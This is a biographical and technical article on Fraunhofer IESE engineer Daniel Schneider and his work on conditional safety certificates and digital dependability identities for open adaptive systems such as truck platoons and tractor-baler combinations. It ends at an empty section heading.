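# Daniel Schneider: safety engineer at Fraunhofer IESE and researcher on runtime certification

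## Career and posts in Kaiserslautern

Daniel Schneider is a German safety engineer who manages the Dependable Systems division at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern, Germany. Safety engineers have to show, before a machine goes into service, that the risk of it hurting someone is acceptably low. Since about 2009, Schneider has worked on machines that connect during operation to other machines their designers have never seen, so nobody can fully establish their safety in advance. In his 2014 doctoral thesis, he proposed that such machines carry safety certificates, which experts approve beforehand and the machines combine and check when they connect.

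Schneider's employer, Fraunhofer IESE, belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a non-profit organisation for applied research that had 76 institutes and research units and more than 30,000 employees at the start of 2022. According to IESE's *Annual Report 2021/2022*, about two thirds of Fraunhofer's contract-research money comes from industry contracts and publicly funded projects, and roughly another third comes from the federal and state governments as base funding. IESE had 184 core staff and a 2021 budget of €17.6 million. Researchers there usually need a company or a public programme to pay for their ideas, so they are under some pressure to develop usable ones.

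The institute has three divisions. It lists four departments in Schneider's: Data Science, Safety Engineering, Security Engineering and Digital Health Engineering. The Data Science department covers the safety of AI systems as well as new uses of AI. Schneider's remit as a manager is therefore much wider than his own research and includes cyber security and the digitisation of healthcare.

### From airship middleware to a division, 2005–2026

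Schneider has published a lot, but very little about himself. His author page at Fraunhofer IESE lists his job title and articles, and his profile on the conference site researchr, *Daniel Schneider*, lists his affiliation and contributions from 2018 to 2023. Neither gives his first degree or the year he joined the institute. Most of the dates before 2014 come from bibliographies, which need some care because his name is common. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists him as *Daniel Schneider 0001* to distinguish him from eleven namesakes. One works at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, also in Kaiserslautern, and another at a different Fraunhofer institute.

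His early papers deal with communication between devices. In 2005 he and Alexander Geraldy published a paper in German on tailoring an airship's communication middleware, the software layer that passes messages between a network and the applications using it. In 2007 he and four co-authors wrote about specifying service quality in "ambient intelligence" systems, surroundings full of small computers that respond to the people in them. In 2008 he and Christian Peper wrote about components for adaptive ad-hoc systems, which devices form on the spot and which adjust their behaviour as conditions change.

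None of these titles mentions safety, but the 2007 topic is close to Schneider's later work on certificates. A service-quality specification guarantees how fast or how reliably one device will deliver a service to another, and his certificates provide similar guarantees between devices about safety.

Schneider changed subject in 2009 with a paper on runtime safety models, written with Mario Trapp, then head of IESE's Embedded Systems division. A year later the two used the phrase "conditional safety certificates" in a title. In an interview in the institute's 2024 magazine, *Verlässlichkeit von Systemen* ("Dependability of Systems"), Schneider said the group had worked for more than 15 years on what it used to call "Models@Runtime", models of a system that are used and kept up to date while it operates. He now describes them as an early form of the digital twin, a continuously updated digital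 image of a machine.

He received his doctorate from the technical university (TU) in Kaiserslautern in 2014. Fraunhofer Verlag published his 228-page thesis, *Conditional Safety Certification for Open Adaptive Systems*, as volume 48 of a series of doctoral theses that the institute edits. He uses "open adaptive system" to mean a system that can join with unknown partner systems during operation and can also change its own behaviour.

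In May 2017 Schneider spoke at an industry meeting in Bremen as "Dr. Daniel Schneider, Fraunhofer IESE". The programme lists only names and employers, so his rank at the time is unclear. By 2024, when he gave the magazine interview, he was Division Manager Dependable Systems, and he still held the post in November 2026. These sources do not give the year of his appointment or mention any earlier leadership posts. He continued to publish as a manager. The bibliography *Daniel Schneider* on csauthors.net lists papers from 2024 on self-adaptive architectures for automated driving and on microprocessors in household appliances, and one from 2025 on dependent failures, which are linked, for instance because two components fail from the same cause.

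### The people he has worked with

Trapp was Schneider's most important collaborator on the early work. Trapp received his doctorate from TU Kaiserslautern in 2005, joined IESE that year as head of a department for safety-critical software, and ran the Embedded Systems division from 2009 to 2017. He and Schneider wrote thirteen publications together between 2009 and 2018, including the papers that introduced the certificates.

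On 1 January 2018 Trapp became acting director of Fraunhofer ESK in Munich, now the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS). His appointment became permanent in May 2019, and he has also been a full professor at the Technical University of Munich since June 2022, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. habil. Mario Trapp*. dblp's list, which runs to mid-2024, has only one joint entry by Trapp and Schneider after 2018, a reissue of a 2015 paper. Fraunhofer IESE and IKS still cooperate. They set up LOPAAS with the University of York in England, a three-year, €3 million project to develop a reference safety architecture for autonomous systems, particularly automated vehicles.

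Rasmus Adler has worked on the safety of software-intensive systems since 2006 and wrote his doctorate on the safety of adaptive systems, according to his profile at the research network ICT-AGRI-FOOD. He then spent several years supporting industrial and research projects under the safety standards of the car, automation, railway and medical industries. He is now IESE's programme manager for autonomous systems, as listed in bidt's *Dr.-Ing. Rasmus Adler*. His first paper with Schneider dates from 2010, with Trapp as third author. From 2016 to 2019 the two published together every year, mostly on autonomous vehicles and on judging risk while a system is running.

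Peter Liggesmeyer has been IESE's executive director since 2015. He also holds the chair of software engineering at the university in Kaiserslautern, now called RPTU, and was president of the German Informatics Society from 2014 to 2017, according to the institute's profile *Director Prof. Dr.-Ing. habil. Peter Liggesmeyer*. He has co-authored only a few of Schneider's papers, including a 2013 roadmap for the safety of cyber-physical systems, which are networked computers that sense and act on the physical world, and a 2024 paper about managing risk during operation.

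Jan Reich first published with Schneider in 2018, on generating runtime safety models partly automatically. He was then an expert scientist at the institute, working on "dynamic assurances" for connected autonomous systems. He coordinated the framework for the safety argument in PEGASUS VVM, a German project on verifying and validating automated vehicles (Fraunhofer IESE, *Jan Reich*). Since 2024 he has headed the Safety Engineering department, one of four in Schneider's division and the one whose work is closest to the thesis.

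### Hazards, integrity levels and safety cases

Platooning illustrates what these people do. Trucks drive automatically and very close together, using the slipstream to save fuel. In an interview for the 2021/2022 annual report, Adler called it "a kind of 'virtual drawbar'". The truck in front might send a radio message that it is braking, and the truck behind might rely on that message.

Safety work begins with hazards. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, and here one hazard is that the rear truck brakes too late. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, has engineers rate each hazard in each driving situation on three scales. Severity (S1 to S3) describes how bad the injuries would be. Exposure (E1 to E4) describes how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would matter, and controllability (C1 to C3) how hard it is for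 the people involved to avert the accident. The standard sets out the result as a table, but the table follows a simple sum:

- S + E + C = 7 gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) A
- 8 gives level B
- 9 gives level C
- 10 gives level D

Ordinary quality management is enough for totals below 7. A truck that brakes late a few metres behind another at motorway speed would plausibly rate S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10 and so give level D.

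An integrity level specifies how rigorously developers must treat one requirement, in this case "brake in time when the truck ahead brakes", rather than how safe the finished product is. It determines which analyses and tests the standard calls for and how often the hardware may fail. For level D, the target is fewer than one random hardware failure that would violate the requirement per 100 million hours of operation.

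The developers then assemble a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The argument is usually structured as a tree. The top claim is that the truck is acceptably safe to drive in a platoon. The claims below it address individual hazards, and the lowest level contains the evidence, such as test reports or a fault tree, which is a diagram of the combinations of component failures that would produce a hazard. Certification is the formal step in which an authority or an independent assessor examines all this and accepts the system for service.

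### Why the standards expect a closed system

The difficult part is the phrase "in a stated context". To argue that the rear truck will brake in time, its engineers need to know how quickly the front truck sends its message, how the front truck's brake sensor can fail, and to what integrity level the front truck's maker developed the whole chain. A company that builds both trucks has this information, but if the front truck is an unfamiliar model that joined the convoy five minutes ago, nobody had it when the rear truck was being designed.

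Schneider gave a talk, *Safety in Open Systems*, at a meeting of the association SafeTRANS in Bremen on 18 May 2017. In the abstract, he wrote that the established methods and standards assume "that systems and contexts are completely known", and that engineers can no longer count on this. The complexity and uncertainty they face during development can make the usual diligent analysis very hard or impossible.

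Other speakers that day faced a more specific form of the same difficulty. In the SafeTRANS (2017) programme, Uwe Beher and Thomas Weyrath of the engineering company ESG described cars that use internet data to decide whether it is safe to overtake on a stretch of country road with poor visibility. Nobody had qualified the sources of these data for safety-relevant decisions, so ESG proposed processing steps to refine the raw data into what it called *Stahldaten* ("steel data"), which would be fit for that use.

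"Completely known" is a little too strong as a description of the standards. ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a component as a "safety element out of context", without knowing which vehicle it will end up in. The supplier writes down assumptions about the vehicle, and whoever integrates the component then checks that they hold. The standard has no procedure for a check after delivery, with no engineer present, when two products meet on the road. The two summaries of Schneider's thesis differ on whether existing approaches could be adapted to such cases. The thesis abstract states that established assurance and certification approaches "are not applicable" to open adaptive systems, while the publisher's description of the book adds "without modifications". The second version is easier to defend and fits a proposal that keeps much of existing practice.

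Peter Munk, an engineer at the car supplier Bosch, made a related complaint in IESE's 2021/2022 annual report. Munk, whose SafeOps project Bosch ran in cooperation with IESE, said that ISO 26262 and similar standards were written in the belief that a system has to be safe when it is deployed. Manufacturers produce a great many documents to prove this, but they now want to add features to cars after the start of production, and each addition means producing documents again. Munk was speaking as the institute's partner in its own publication, so he is hardly neutral, but Bosch does have to do the extra work he described. His problem is also milder than Schneider's, because engineers who update their own company's car know what they are changing and can redo the analysis before they release it.

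The conventional approach is to assume the worst case. The rear truck's designers could suppose that every truck ahead has a slow radio and a poor sensor, and choose the gap accordingly. This would be safe but would lose most of the fuel saving. Worst-case assumptions have a similar effect on automated vehicles, which passengers tend to find slow and hesitant. The LOPAAS partners describe assuring safety without restrictions so severe that the added value disappears as a central challenge. Schneider made the same argument in the 2024 interview, saying that a system that can assess its actual situation need not act on worst-case estimates and can do only what safety requires.

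Trapp and Schneider (2014), in *Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems*, surveyed the available methods and concluded that an appropriate way of assuring such systems was still missing. Schneider favours moving some of the checks into operation, where, as he wrote for the Bremen talk, the required information "can potentially be obtained". For this to work, the front truck has to supply the information in a form the rear truck can process, and there must be some reason to trust it. People also have to work out beforehand what the rear truck may safely do for each response the front truck might give.

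## The doctoral work on conditional safety certificates, 2009–2014

Two safe machines do not automatically make a safe pair, so even complete information about the front truck would not show that the trucks are safe together. The computer scientist John Rushby gives a medical example in *Trustworthy Self-Integrating Systems* (2016). Some throat operations use a laser, and patients under general anaesthesia usually breathe extra oxygen. The laser and the anaesthesia machine can each be safe, but together they can burn the patient, so the anaesthetist has to remember not to supply the extra oxygen. When two machines first connect in the field, perhaps nobody has checked the combination for such a hazard.

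### Rushby's "just-in-time certification"

Rushby, of the research institute SRI International in California, had outlined a remedy nine years earlier. Rushby (2007) noted in *Just-in-Time Certification* that the US aviation authority certifies only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and has no procedure for certifying a software component separately. Computer scientists had methods for proving that components work together correctly, but these cover only the data and commands that programs exchange. A jet engine and its thrust reverser also interact physically. Anything above idle thrust can blow off the reverser's doors while they are unlatched. Engineers who studied only the two control programs would never discover that the reverser has to signal the engine to idle.

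Rushby proposed that systems that take their final form in the field should be partly certified at that point. Each component would publish a model of how it behaves and what it needs to operate safely, and software would check these models against each other. Only automated calculations could be moved to this stage, so people would still have to make their judgements earlier. He thought the later check might even be more credible, because engineers at design time have to anticipate every possible state of the system. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015), a chapter that Schneider co-wrote, makes a similar point. If ten unknown properties can each take five values, designers face almost 10 million combinations, but only one remains once the machines have connected.

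Rushby also considered components that work, but less well than usual. If each of *n* components has *m* degraded modes, there are *mⁿ* combinations to analyse. He suggested ranking the modes by severity, with normal operation at level 0. Engineers would then show that if a component's own faults are at level *i* and its partners all deliver level *i* or better, the component also delivers level *i* or better. Schneider's certificates are related in that they offer weaker guarantees under weaker conditions.

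### From the first papers to the thesis

Rushby described his paper as "a call and a manifesto", and it left most of the engineering open. Schneider and Trapp developed one version of the idea over the following years. They later called their early work on conditional certificates, including the 2010 paper, "initial solution concepts". *A safety engineering framework for open adaptive systems* (Schneider and Trapp, 2011) addressed how engineers specify a certificate and convert it into a model that machines can process, and how machines evaluate that model during operation. *Conditional safety certification of open adaptive systems* (Schneider and Trapp, 2013), a journal article, has an almost identical abstract and is probably a fuller account of the same work. Schneider's 2014 thesis combined these elements with protocols for the runtime evaluation and with guidance on the safety engineering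 that must precede it.

In their survey of the same year, Trapp and Schneider compared four degrees of runtime assurance. Machines could evaluate finished certificates, as in Schneider's approach, work with complete safety cases, repeat parts of verification and validation, or carry out their own hazard analysis. Each step gives the machine more of the safety expert's work and makes the approach harder to build and to get accepted.

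This caution was justified because IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, prohibits dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself during operation. In *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems*, Trapp (2015) considered such standards outdated for open systems, but described their basic ideas as "a corridor we cannot leave" if the new methods were to gain acceptance. An approach that leaves the safety argument to human experts stays much closer to those ideas than one in which machines construct the argument.

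### How a conditional certificate works

A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, begins with an ordinary safety case, but the engineers work out several variants of the machine's surroundings instead of assuming one, and establish what the machine can guarantee in each. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) specify in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* that safety experts, independent organisations or authorised bodies should issue the certificate after a strict manual check of the argument and its evidence.

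A guarantee is a statement about the safety of the machine's service, for example that a particular failure will not occur, with the integrity level to which this holds. It can have two kinds of condition. A demand concerns other systems, for instance that a partner must prevent a certain failure of the signal it sends. Runtime evidence is something the machine monitors during operation, such as the state of a sensor or the delay on a radio link. Each condition is either true or false, and the certificate combines them with "and" and "or". Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, the introduction to a handbook for practitioners, calls the resulting diagrams Boolean success trees. A success tree is the counterpart of a fault tree and shows which combinations of conditions support a guarantee.

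When machines connect, they exchange these certificates and match the demands in one against the guarantees in another. The evaluation starts with the systems that depend on no others. They determine their guarantees from their own runtime evidence and pass them to the systems that use their services. Those systems do the same, until the result reaches the system responsible for the joint task. The outcome can be a yes or no, or a choice of configuration, such as a lower maximum speed.

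Conditional certificates need to offer more than one set of conditions per machine. Trapp and Schneider pointed out that a single fixed set would rarely allow approval, because different manufacturers do not harmonise their certificates. With several variants, two are more likely to match.

Schneider showed a simple certificate for emergency braking in *Safety-critical systems with Machine Learning component*, a 2022 talk to a working group on dependable computing. The coefficient of friction, µ, measures how well the tyres grip the road.

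| Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The car stops within 10 m | µ above 0.9 and maximum brake force above 15,000 N |
| The car stops within 20 m | µ between 0.7 and 0.9 |
| No guarantee | µ below 0.7, or heavy rain |

Separate monitors for the brakes, the vehicle and the environment supply the values. On a dry road with good brakes, the car can offer the 10 m guarantee to any function or vehicle that relies on it. If the friction drops to 0.8, the 20 m guarantee replaces the 10 m one. In heavy rain, other systems cannot rely on any braking guarantee from the car.

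Schneider's slide is only a sketch, with dots standing for further conditions. Speed must be one of them. A car braking at the limit of its grip needs a distance of *v*²/(2µ*g*) to stop, where *v* is its speed, µ the coefficient of friction and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At a friction of 0.9, and ignoring reaction time, it can stop within 10 m from about 48 km/h, but not from 60. Weight also matters, because a braking force of 15,000 N is just enough to use all of that grip in a car of about 1.7 tonnes. Experts have to work out and prove such dependencies beforehand, which is far harder than the calculation made in the car.

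### The tractor and the round baler

The braking certificate covers a single vehicle. Schneider's group has usually used a round baler, a farm machine that picks up cut hay or straw and rolls it into bales, as its example of cooperation between machines. Under a scheme called tractor implement management, the baler can control the tractor that pulls it, including its speed and steering. The baler may also use data from the tractor and from sensors made by other companies, such as a scanner that detects the row of cut crop ahead.

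An industry body, the AEF, publishes guidelines for the interfaces, so the baler's manufacturer knows which commands a tractor will recognise, but not how safely any particular tractor will carry them out. In the example, Schneider and colleagues assume the manufacturers have agreed that whoever makes the application that runs the joint task is responsible for the safety of the whole cooperation. Here that is the baler's manufacturer, so it has to analyse hazards in machines it did not build.

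One such hazard is that the tractor accelerates or steers when it should not. EMC2's *WP6*, a set of slides from a European research project, lists others involving the hydraulic valves. Unwanted hydraulic flow could open the baler's rear gate at the wrong moment. The cause could be a failed sensor, a fault in either machine's control unit or an unwarranted request from a third company's device.

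The manufacturer then sorts the causes by where they arise. It deals with those inside the baler by conventional means, such as redundant sensors, and turns those outside into demands and runtime evidence. For example, the certificate might contain a demand that the tractor prevent unwanted acceleration to a stated integrity level. If a tractor met this demand in full, the baler could work at its normal speed. If the tractor offered only a lower level, the certificate might permit automatic baling at a lower speed, and if it offered no guarantee, the farmer would have to drive.

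The baler's manufacturer only has to consider the systems on which the baler directly depends. If the tractor's guarantee depends on a satellite receiver, the tractor's certificate covers that dependency. This limits the work and means the tractor's manufacturer does not have to disclose how it achieved the guarantee. Trapp and Schneider noted that such certificates contain no information about a system's internal design.

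### What the validation supports

According to the abstract of the thesis, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems*, the validation showed that the approach "is feasible and can be operationalized effectively", but it also revealed limitations. The abstract does not specify the limitations or the test cases, and it contains no measurements. Feasibility here means that engineers can write the certificates and machines can evaluate them. It does not establish that certified combinations have fewer accidents, or that an authority would let a machine into service on this basis.

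In his 2022 talk, Schneider said that work on evaluating and improving ConSerts had continued since 2013 in the car industry, agriculture, manufacturing and medicine. His slide lists these domains but gives no results. Schneider and his co-authors discuss several of the main limitations in their 2024 paper.

### Objections and replies

The most serious problem is an unforeseen hazard. If the manufacturer did not consider oxygen, the laser's certificate will contain no demand about it, and the automatic evaluation will approve the combination. Trapp and Schneider conceded that systems may be unsafe in combination even when every demand is met, and that they often need additional checks once combined.

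Schneider and his colleagues answer that one system has to organise the cooperation rather than leave it to chance, and that the maker of that system has to analyse the joint task in advance. In the operating theatre, somebody would develop an application for laser surgery and consider the oxygen supply while doing so. This works well for baling, where the manufacturer knows the task and lacks only the details of the tractor. It also narrows the claim considerably, since ConSerts can handle unfamiliar partners only in a task that somebody has planned. Trapp's 2015 work described open systems as equal partners, with no system above them that knows the whole, whereas ConSerts put one system in charge for as long as the cooperation lasts.

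Even within a familiar task, the certificate covers only the variants its authors wrote down. Suppose friction is 0.95 but the brakes can deliver only 14,000 N. The braking table offers no guarantee, because the first row requires more force and the second requires less friction. Yet a 1.7-tonne car travelling at 48 km/h would stop in about 11 m. A careful author would add this case, but there will always be others. A missing variant reduces performance but not safety. A short list also lets an expert check every variant.

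The need for shared interfaces is more a commercial obstacle than a technical one, because competing manufacturers have to agree on what a guarantee means, how to express it and who is responsible for the joint task. Schneider and his colleagues call the lack of common formats and protocols a significant hindrance. Agriculture is a favourable case because the AEF guidelines already existed, and other industries may not follow as easily. Manufacturers also need some reason to believe each other's certificates. Rushby worried in 2007 that faulty components might publish incorrect models and that hostile components might publish false ones. He suggested authentication, and accepting models only from components certified to report accurately even as they fail. ConSerts rely on the issuing body for part of this trust, but its approval cannot prevent a sensor from giving a wrong reading later.

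ConSerts also mean more work for engineers, who have to argue and document several variants instead of one. Fraunhofer IESE's *Safety Engineering Lifecycle with ConSerts* adds a separate domain engineering process to the usual steps. Schneider and his colleagues acknowledge the extra work, but say that the method is fairly lightweight and that software could do some of the work. There may be savings elsewhere. In avionics, according to Trapp and Schneider, verification and certification make up 60 to 70% of development costs, and recertifying even a small change can cost as much as the original certification. Fraunhofer IESE also recommends using the certificates during development for products with many variants. The 2024 paper gives no cost figures that would help show whether the savings exceed the extra work.

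Boolean logic cannot calculate with probabilities. A friction estimate of 0.91 from a poor sensor passes the test just as well as 0.99 from a good one. A certificate can include a fixed level of confidence for a guarantee, as Schneider's slide does, but "and" and "or" cannot recalculate that figure when the sensor becomes less certain. Schneider and his colleagues suggest that more powerful logic could handle probabilities and vague conditions. They also defend the simple version because developers can build it with common safety methods and to a high integrity level, which is a strong argument for a component that decides whether a tractor may drive itself.

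### Rushby's reading and Müller's alternative

Rushby, who was not part of the Kaiserslautern group, returned to the subject in 2016 and discussed Trapp and Schneider's survey. He interpreted runtime certificates as suited to the simplest cases, in which the whole is safe as long as each system maintains its own local safety objective. He also doubted that "at runtime" was the right label for all four of the survey's categories, since most of the analysis takes place when systems are integrated. He reviewed the concepts but did not test them.

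Sebastian Müller (2019) made a similar criticism in much more detail in *Contract-Based Safety Certification for the Dynamic Adaptation Behavior of Networked Embedded Systems*. This is not an outside assessment, because Müller wrote it as a doctoral thesis at the same university as Schneider, supervised by Liggesmeyer, the director of Schneider's institute. He called ConSerts a promising strategy but found they leave very little room for change once the machines are working together. Runtime evidence mainly confirms that the conditions from the moment of connection still hold. If a crucial piece of evidence disappears, the systems either switch to another prepared mode or end the joint function and negotiate again. Each mode is certified as a whole, so it is difficult to adjust a single parameter, such as the distance between two vehicles.

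Müller wrote that it is an advantage, when attaching new equipment, that the machine has so little responsibility for safety during operation. Vehicles that drive together need more flexibility, so he proposed "dynamic safety contracts" for them. These keep the structure of demands and guarantees but evaluate the situation continuously, and they can use quantities as well as true-or-false values. A vehicle could then increase its following distance as the data from the other vehicles deteriorated, without leaving the joint mode.

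Müller acknowledged that his more flexible contracts are hard to specify well with only the knowledge available at design time, and that they require extensive testing. He applied them to simulated convoys and to automated parking, connected no more than five contract modules at once, and left trials in real applications to later research. He also noted that his contracts can compare similar pieces of runtime evidence but cannot establish whether a single piece is correct. ConSerts have the same weakness. If the friction monitor reports 0.95 on an icy road, the certificate will still give the 10 m guarantee.

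## European projects and machine-readable safety records, 2014–2021

A ConSert is of little use to a manufacturer if its competitors do not issue them, so Schneider's group could not put the idea into practice alone. After his thesis, Schneider pursued it in European consortia with car, railway and medical companies. In 2014 he co-wrote a paper on trust and certification in cyber-physical systems with Eric Armengaud of AVL List, an engineering company in Graz, Austria. The two later worked together on EMC2 and DEIS, the main projects of these years.

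### EMC2 and certificates for shared computers

EMC2 dealt with embedded microcontrollers, the small computers built into machines. The consortium published a report on its first two years in 2016, so the work probably began around 2014. dblp lists Schneider as the twelfth of the report's 28 authors, which shows that he took part but doesn't suggest that he had a leading role.

One work package covered qualification and certification. For the design phase, the partners connected software tools so that engineers could trace each claim in a safety case to a requirement and then to the evidence. For operation, they used ConSerts, with the tractor and baler as the example. They also extended ConSerts to applications that share a computer. An application that a farmer downloads onto a control unit competes for processor time with the software already there, so its certificate must include demands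 on the hardware it runs on as well as on the machines around it.

According to EMC2, the partners also helped prepare the third edition of IEC 61508, the standard that prohibits dynamic reconfiguration. Their stated subject was coordinating safety with cyber security, not the prohibition.

### The digital dependability identity

A ConSert contains the result of a safety analysis but not the analysis itself. That is enough for two machines that meet in a field, but a truck manufacturer that buys a brake controller also needs the analysis, because it has to fit the supplier's fault trees and test results into a safety case for the whole truck. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021), first presented at a conference in 2015, proposed one kind of record for both purposes, the digital dependability identity (DDI). "Dependability" covers reliability, availability and security as well as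 safety, but the paper works out only the safety part.

A DDI describes one component or system. It contains claims about what the system guarantees to others, the analyses and models that support those claims, and the demands other systems must meet. It can also include a level of trust in whoever issued it. Engineers produce it during design, issue it when they release the product and keep it up to date for as long as the product is in use.

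In a DDI, software can follow the link from a claim to its evidence, such as a fault tree. The usual notations for safety cases only refer to the evidence in ordinary language. If somebody changes the fault tree, the argument stays the same, and an engineer has to notice that it no longer holds.

The truck manufacturer would send its requirements to the brake supplier. The supplier would build its argument with its existing tools and export the result as a DDI, leaving out details it wants to keep secret. The manufacturer would then merge this with the DDIs of other components. When a component changed, software would help find the affected claims. This could save a lot of work. Schneider and colleagues write that it is not unusual for car companies to assure the safety of more than a thousand variants of a powertrain controller in a year.

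The companies can use different tools, but they need a common format. This is the Open Dependability Exchange (ODE) metamodel, which defines what kinds of entries a DDI can have and how they can relate to each other. In the 2015 paper's baler example, one machine-readable guarantee reads `SelfAcc{,Standstill}.AgPL = d`. This means that the machine is guaranteed not to start moving by itself from a standstill, to performance level d on the scale used for farm machinery.

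The required level can depend on location. The authors assume that bystanders near houses are at risk for 1 to 10% of the operating time, which leads to level d. Elsewhere they assume 0.1 to 1%, which requires only the less strict level c. A baler with position data could therefore offer full automation in a remote field with a tractor that would not qualify near a playground. The positioning would also have to be safe, which the authors assume is achievable.

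Schneider and his co-authors called ConSerts an "embryonic" DDI, suitable for the check in the field but not for the supply chain. Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, argued that certificates are not enough in the field either. They wanted machines to carry the whole assurance case, so that an algorithm could re-evaluate it whenever sensor data changed the models behind it. They recommended a standard they had helped write, which is also the backbone of ODE. Their approach would give machines more to reason with, but it would also mean that errors in much more software could hurt someone.

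### DEIS, 2017–2019

The European Union funded the development of DDIs through DEIS (Dependability Engineering Innovation for Cyber-Physical Systems), under grant 732242 of its Horizon 2020 research programme. The project started in January 2017, according to Politecnico di Milano's *DEIS* (2017), and its last reporting period ended on 31 December 2019.

Armengaud, Macher and colleagues set out the plan in *DEIS* (2017). Its 18 authors came from ten organisations, including AVL, Siemens, General Motors' propulsion business and the universities of Hull and York. Schneider and Adler represented Fraunhofer IESE. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, places the coordinator in Graz, at AVL's postcode, so IESE was evidently a partner. Schneider's documented role is as a co-author of the plan, a white paper on producing DDIs and six more of the publications listed in CORDIS's *Dependability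 Engineering Innovation for CPS*.

The partners chose four applications:

- **Driver health.** Sensors in the car monitor the driver's vital signs, and automated driving functions can step in if the driver falls ill.
- **Driving simulator.** AVL wanted to test functions such as an assistant that adjusts the car's speed to several traffic lights ahead. A car that cannot see the light would have to rely on information from others.
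- **Railway signalling.** The European Train Control System has equipment on the train and beside the track, often from different suppliers, and each part has its own limit on how often it may cause a hazard.
- **Cancer treatment.** ONCOassist, an app that supports oncologists' decisions, would exchange data with hospital systems.

These applications differ in how much they need DDIs at runtime. The railway partners used them during development, exchanging requirements, models and assessments to reduce the time and cost of certification. In 2019 Reich, Schneider and Marc Zeller of Siemens published a method for this use, in which software checks safety requirements against fault trees and development records. Using DDIs in development is probably easier to sell than using them at runtime, because it doesn't require trains and signals to negotiate with each other.

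The partners reported 35 peer-reviewed papers and made the core technology freely available, partly as open-source software. In their final report, *Dependability Engineering Innovation for CPS* (CORDIS), they said that making use of the results was "very challenging", because DDIs are a set of complementary methods and tools and because the project both developed them and applied them in four industrial use cases. On their reviewers' recommendations, they wrote 20 "tangible outcomes", each a one-page success story. The report names no product in service that carries a DDI.

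### The truck-platooning study

*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) takes an industrial case from DEIS through every step from hazard to certificate. In a platoon of two trucks, a person drives the leader and the system controls the speed of the follower.

The authors first needed a definition of a safe gap. They took it from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for automated driving that Intel and Mobileye published in 2017. With simpler symbols than in the original, the formula is:

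*d* = max(0, *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*c*)

- *d* is the smallest safe gap between the trucks.
- *v* is the follower's speed and *u* the leader's speed when the leader starts to brake.
- *ρ* is the follower's reaction time, which includes the delay on the radio link.
- *a* is the strongest acceleration the follower might apply during that time.
- *b* is the weakest deceleration with which the follower will then brake.
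- *c* is the strongest deceleration the leader can reach.

The first three terms add up to the distance the follower needs to stop if it is still accelerating when the leader brakes. The last term is the leader's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the formula sets the gap to zero.

The hazard is that the real gap is smaller than *d*, and the researchers rated it at ASIL D, the strictest level. They then used fault trees to look for causes. The follower might underestimate the distance it covers while reacting, accelerating or braking, overestimate the leader's braking distance, or fail to keep the calculated gap. Engineers can deal with each quantity in the formula by assuming the worst case or monitoring the actual value. For the leader's braking, they might assume at most 9.81 m/s², the acceleration due to gravity, and justify this with physics. In the study, the trucks monitor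 both speeds and the radio delay.

Next, the authors divided the work between the trucks. They gave the follower overall responsibility, because only the follower can bring the platoon into a safe state if the radio link fails. The leader supplies its speed, which it can measure much better than the truck behind can. The authors had learned from earlier projects to keep such demands between machines few, because manufacturers have to agree on every one.

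The full design-time DDI contains the hazard rating, the fault trees and the whole argument, none of which the trucks need on the road. Each manufacturer has its part certified and reduces it to a ConSert, which consists of guarantees, demands, runtime evidence and the logic that connects them.

| Truck | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Follower | Safe platooning with a small gap | Radio delay under 300 ms, own speed measurement healthy, leader's speed overstated by at most 2 km/h |
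| Follower | Safe platooning with a larger gap | The same, but leader's speed overstated by at most 4 km/h |
| Leader | Speed overstated by at most 2 km/h | Wheel-speed measurement and calculation from engine speed both healthy |
| Leader | Speed overstated by at most 4 km/h | Calculation from engine speed healthy |

Both trucks also have a default entry that guarantees neither safe platooning nor a safe speed value. Only overstating the leader's speed matters here, because the follower would then overestimate the leader's stopping distance and drive too close.

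Suppose the leader's stability control system, which supplies the wheel speeds, fails. The leader can still calculate its speed from the engine, but it replaces its 2 km/h guarantee with a 4 km/h one. The follower's small-gap guarantee then no longer holds, but its larger-gap guarantee does, so the platoon continues with more space between the trucks. The platoon would have had to break up if it had only a single fixed set of conditions.

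The study gives no distances for these two modes, but the formula can be used to estimate them with inputs assumed here for illustration. Both trucks show 80 km/h, and the follower brakes at 5 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.5 s, during which it might accelerate at 1 m/s². The leader brakes at 6 m/s². The follower then needs 62.9 m to stop and the leader 41.2 m. If the leader's speed may be overstated, the follower has to use the lower value in its calculation.

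| Possible overstatement of leader's speed | Leader speed used | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 km/h | 21.7 m |
| 2 km/h | 78 km/h | 23.7 m |
| 4 km/h | 76 km/h | 25.7 m |

Losing the wheel speeds therefore increases the minimum gap by about 2 m. A follower driving at exactly the old minimum would be too close until it dropped back, so its designers would have to include a margin for that delay.

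The other inputs affect the gap more. With the same figures, an extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds about 2.7 m, more than the step from 2 to 4 km/h does. If the designers assumed the leader could brake at 9.81 m/s² instead of 6, the gap would grow from 21.7 to 37.7 m. A certificate that monitors speed precisely but uses the worst case for the leader's brakes would lose most of the possible benefit. The leader's real braking ability is also harder to establish than its speed, because it depends on the leader's load and on the road.

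The study shows that engineers can derive a pair of matching certificates from an ordinary safety analysis in traceable steps. This is useful because earlier work on ConSerts had left much of this engineering open. The study covers only the speed and spacing of two trucks, not their steering. It reports no test drives, so it provides no evidence that platoons with such certificates have fewer collisions, or that drivers and radio links behave as assumed in the conditions.

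### Attacks as well as faults

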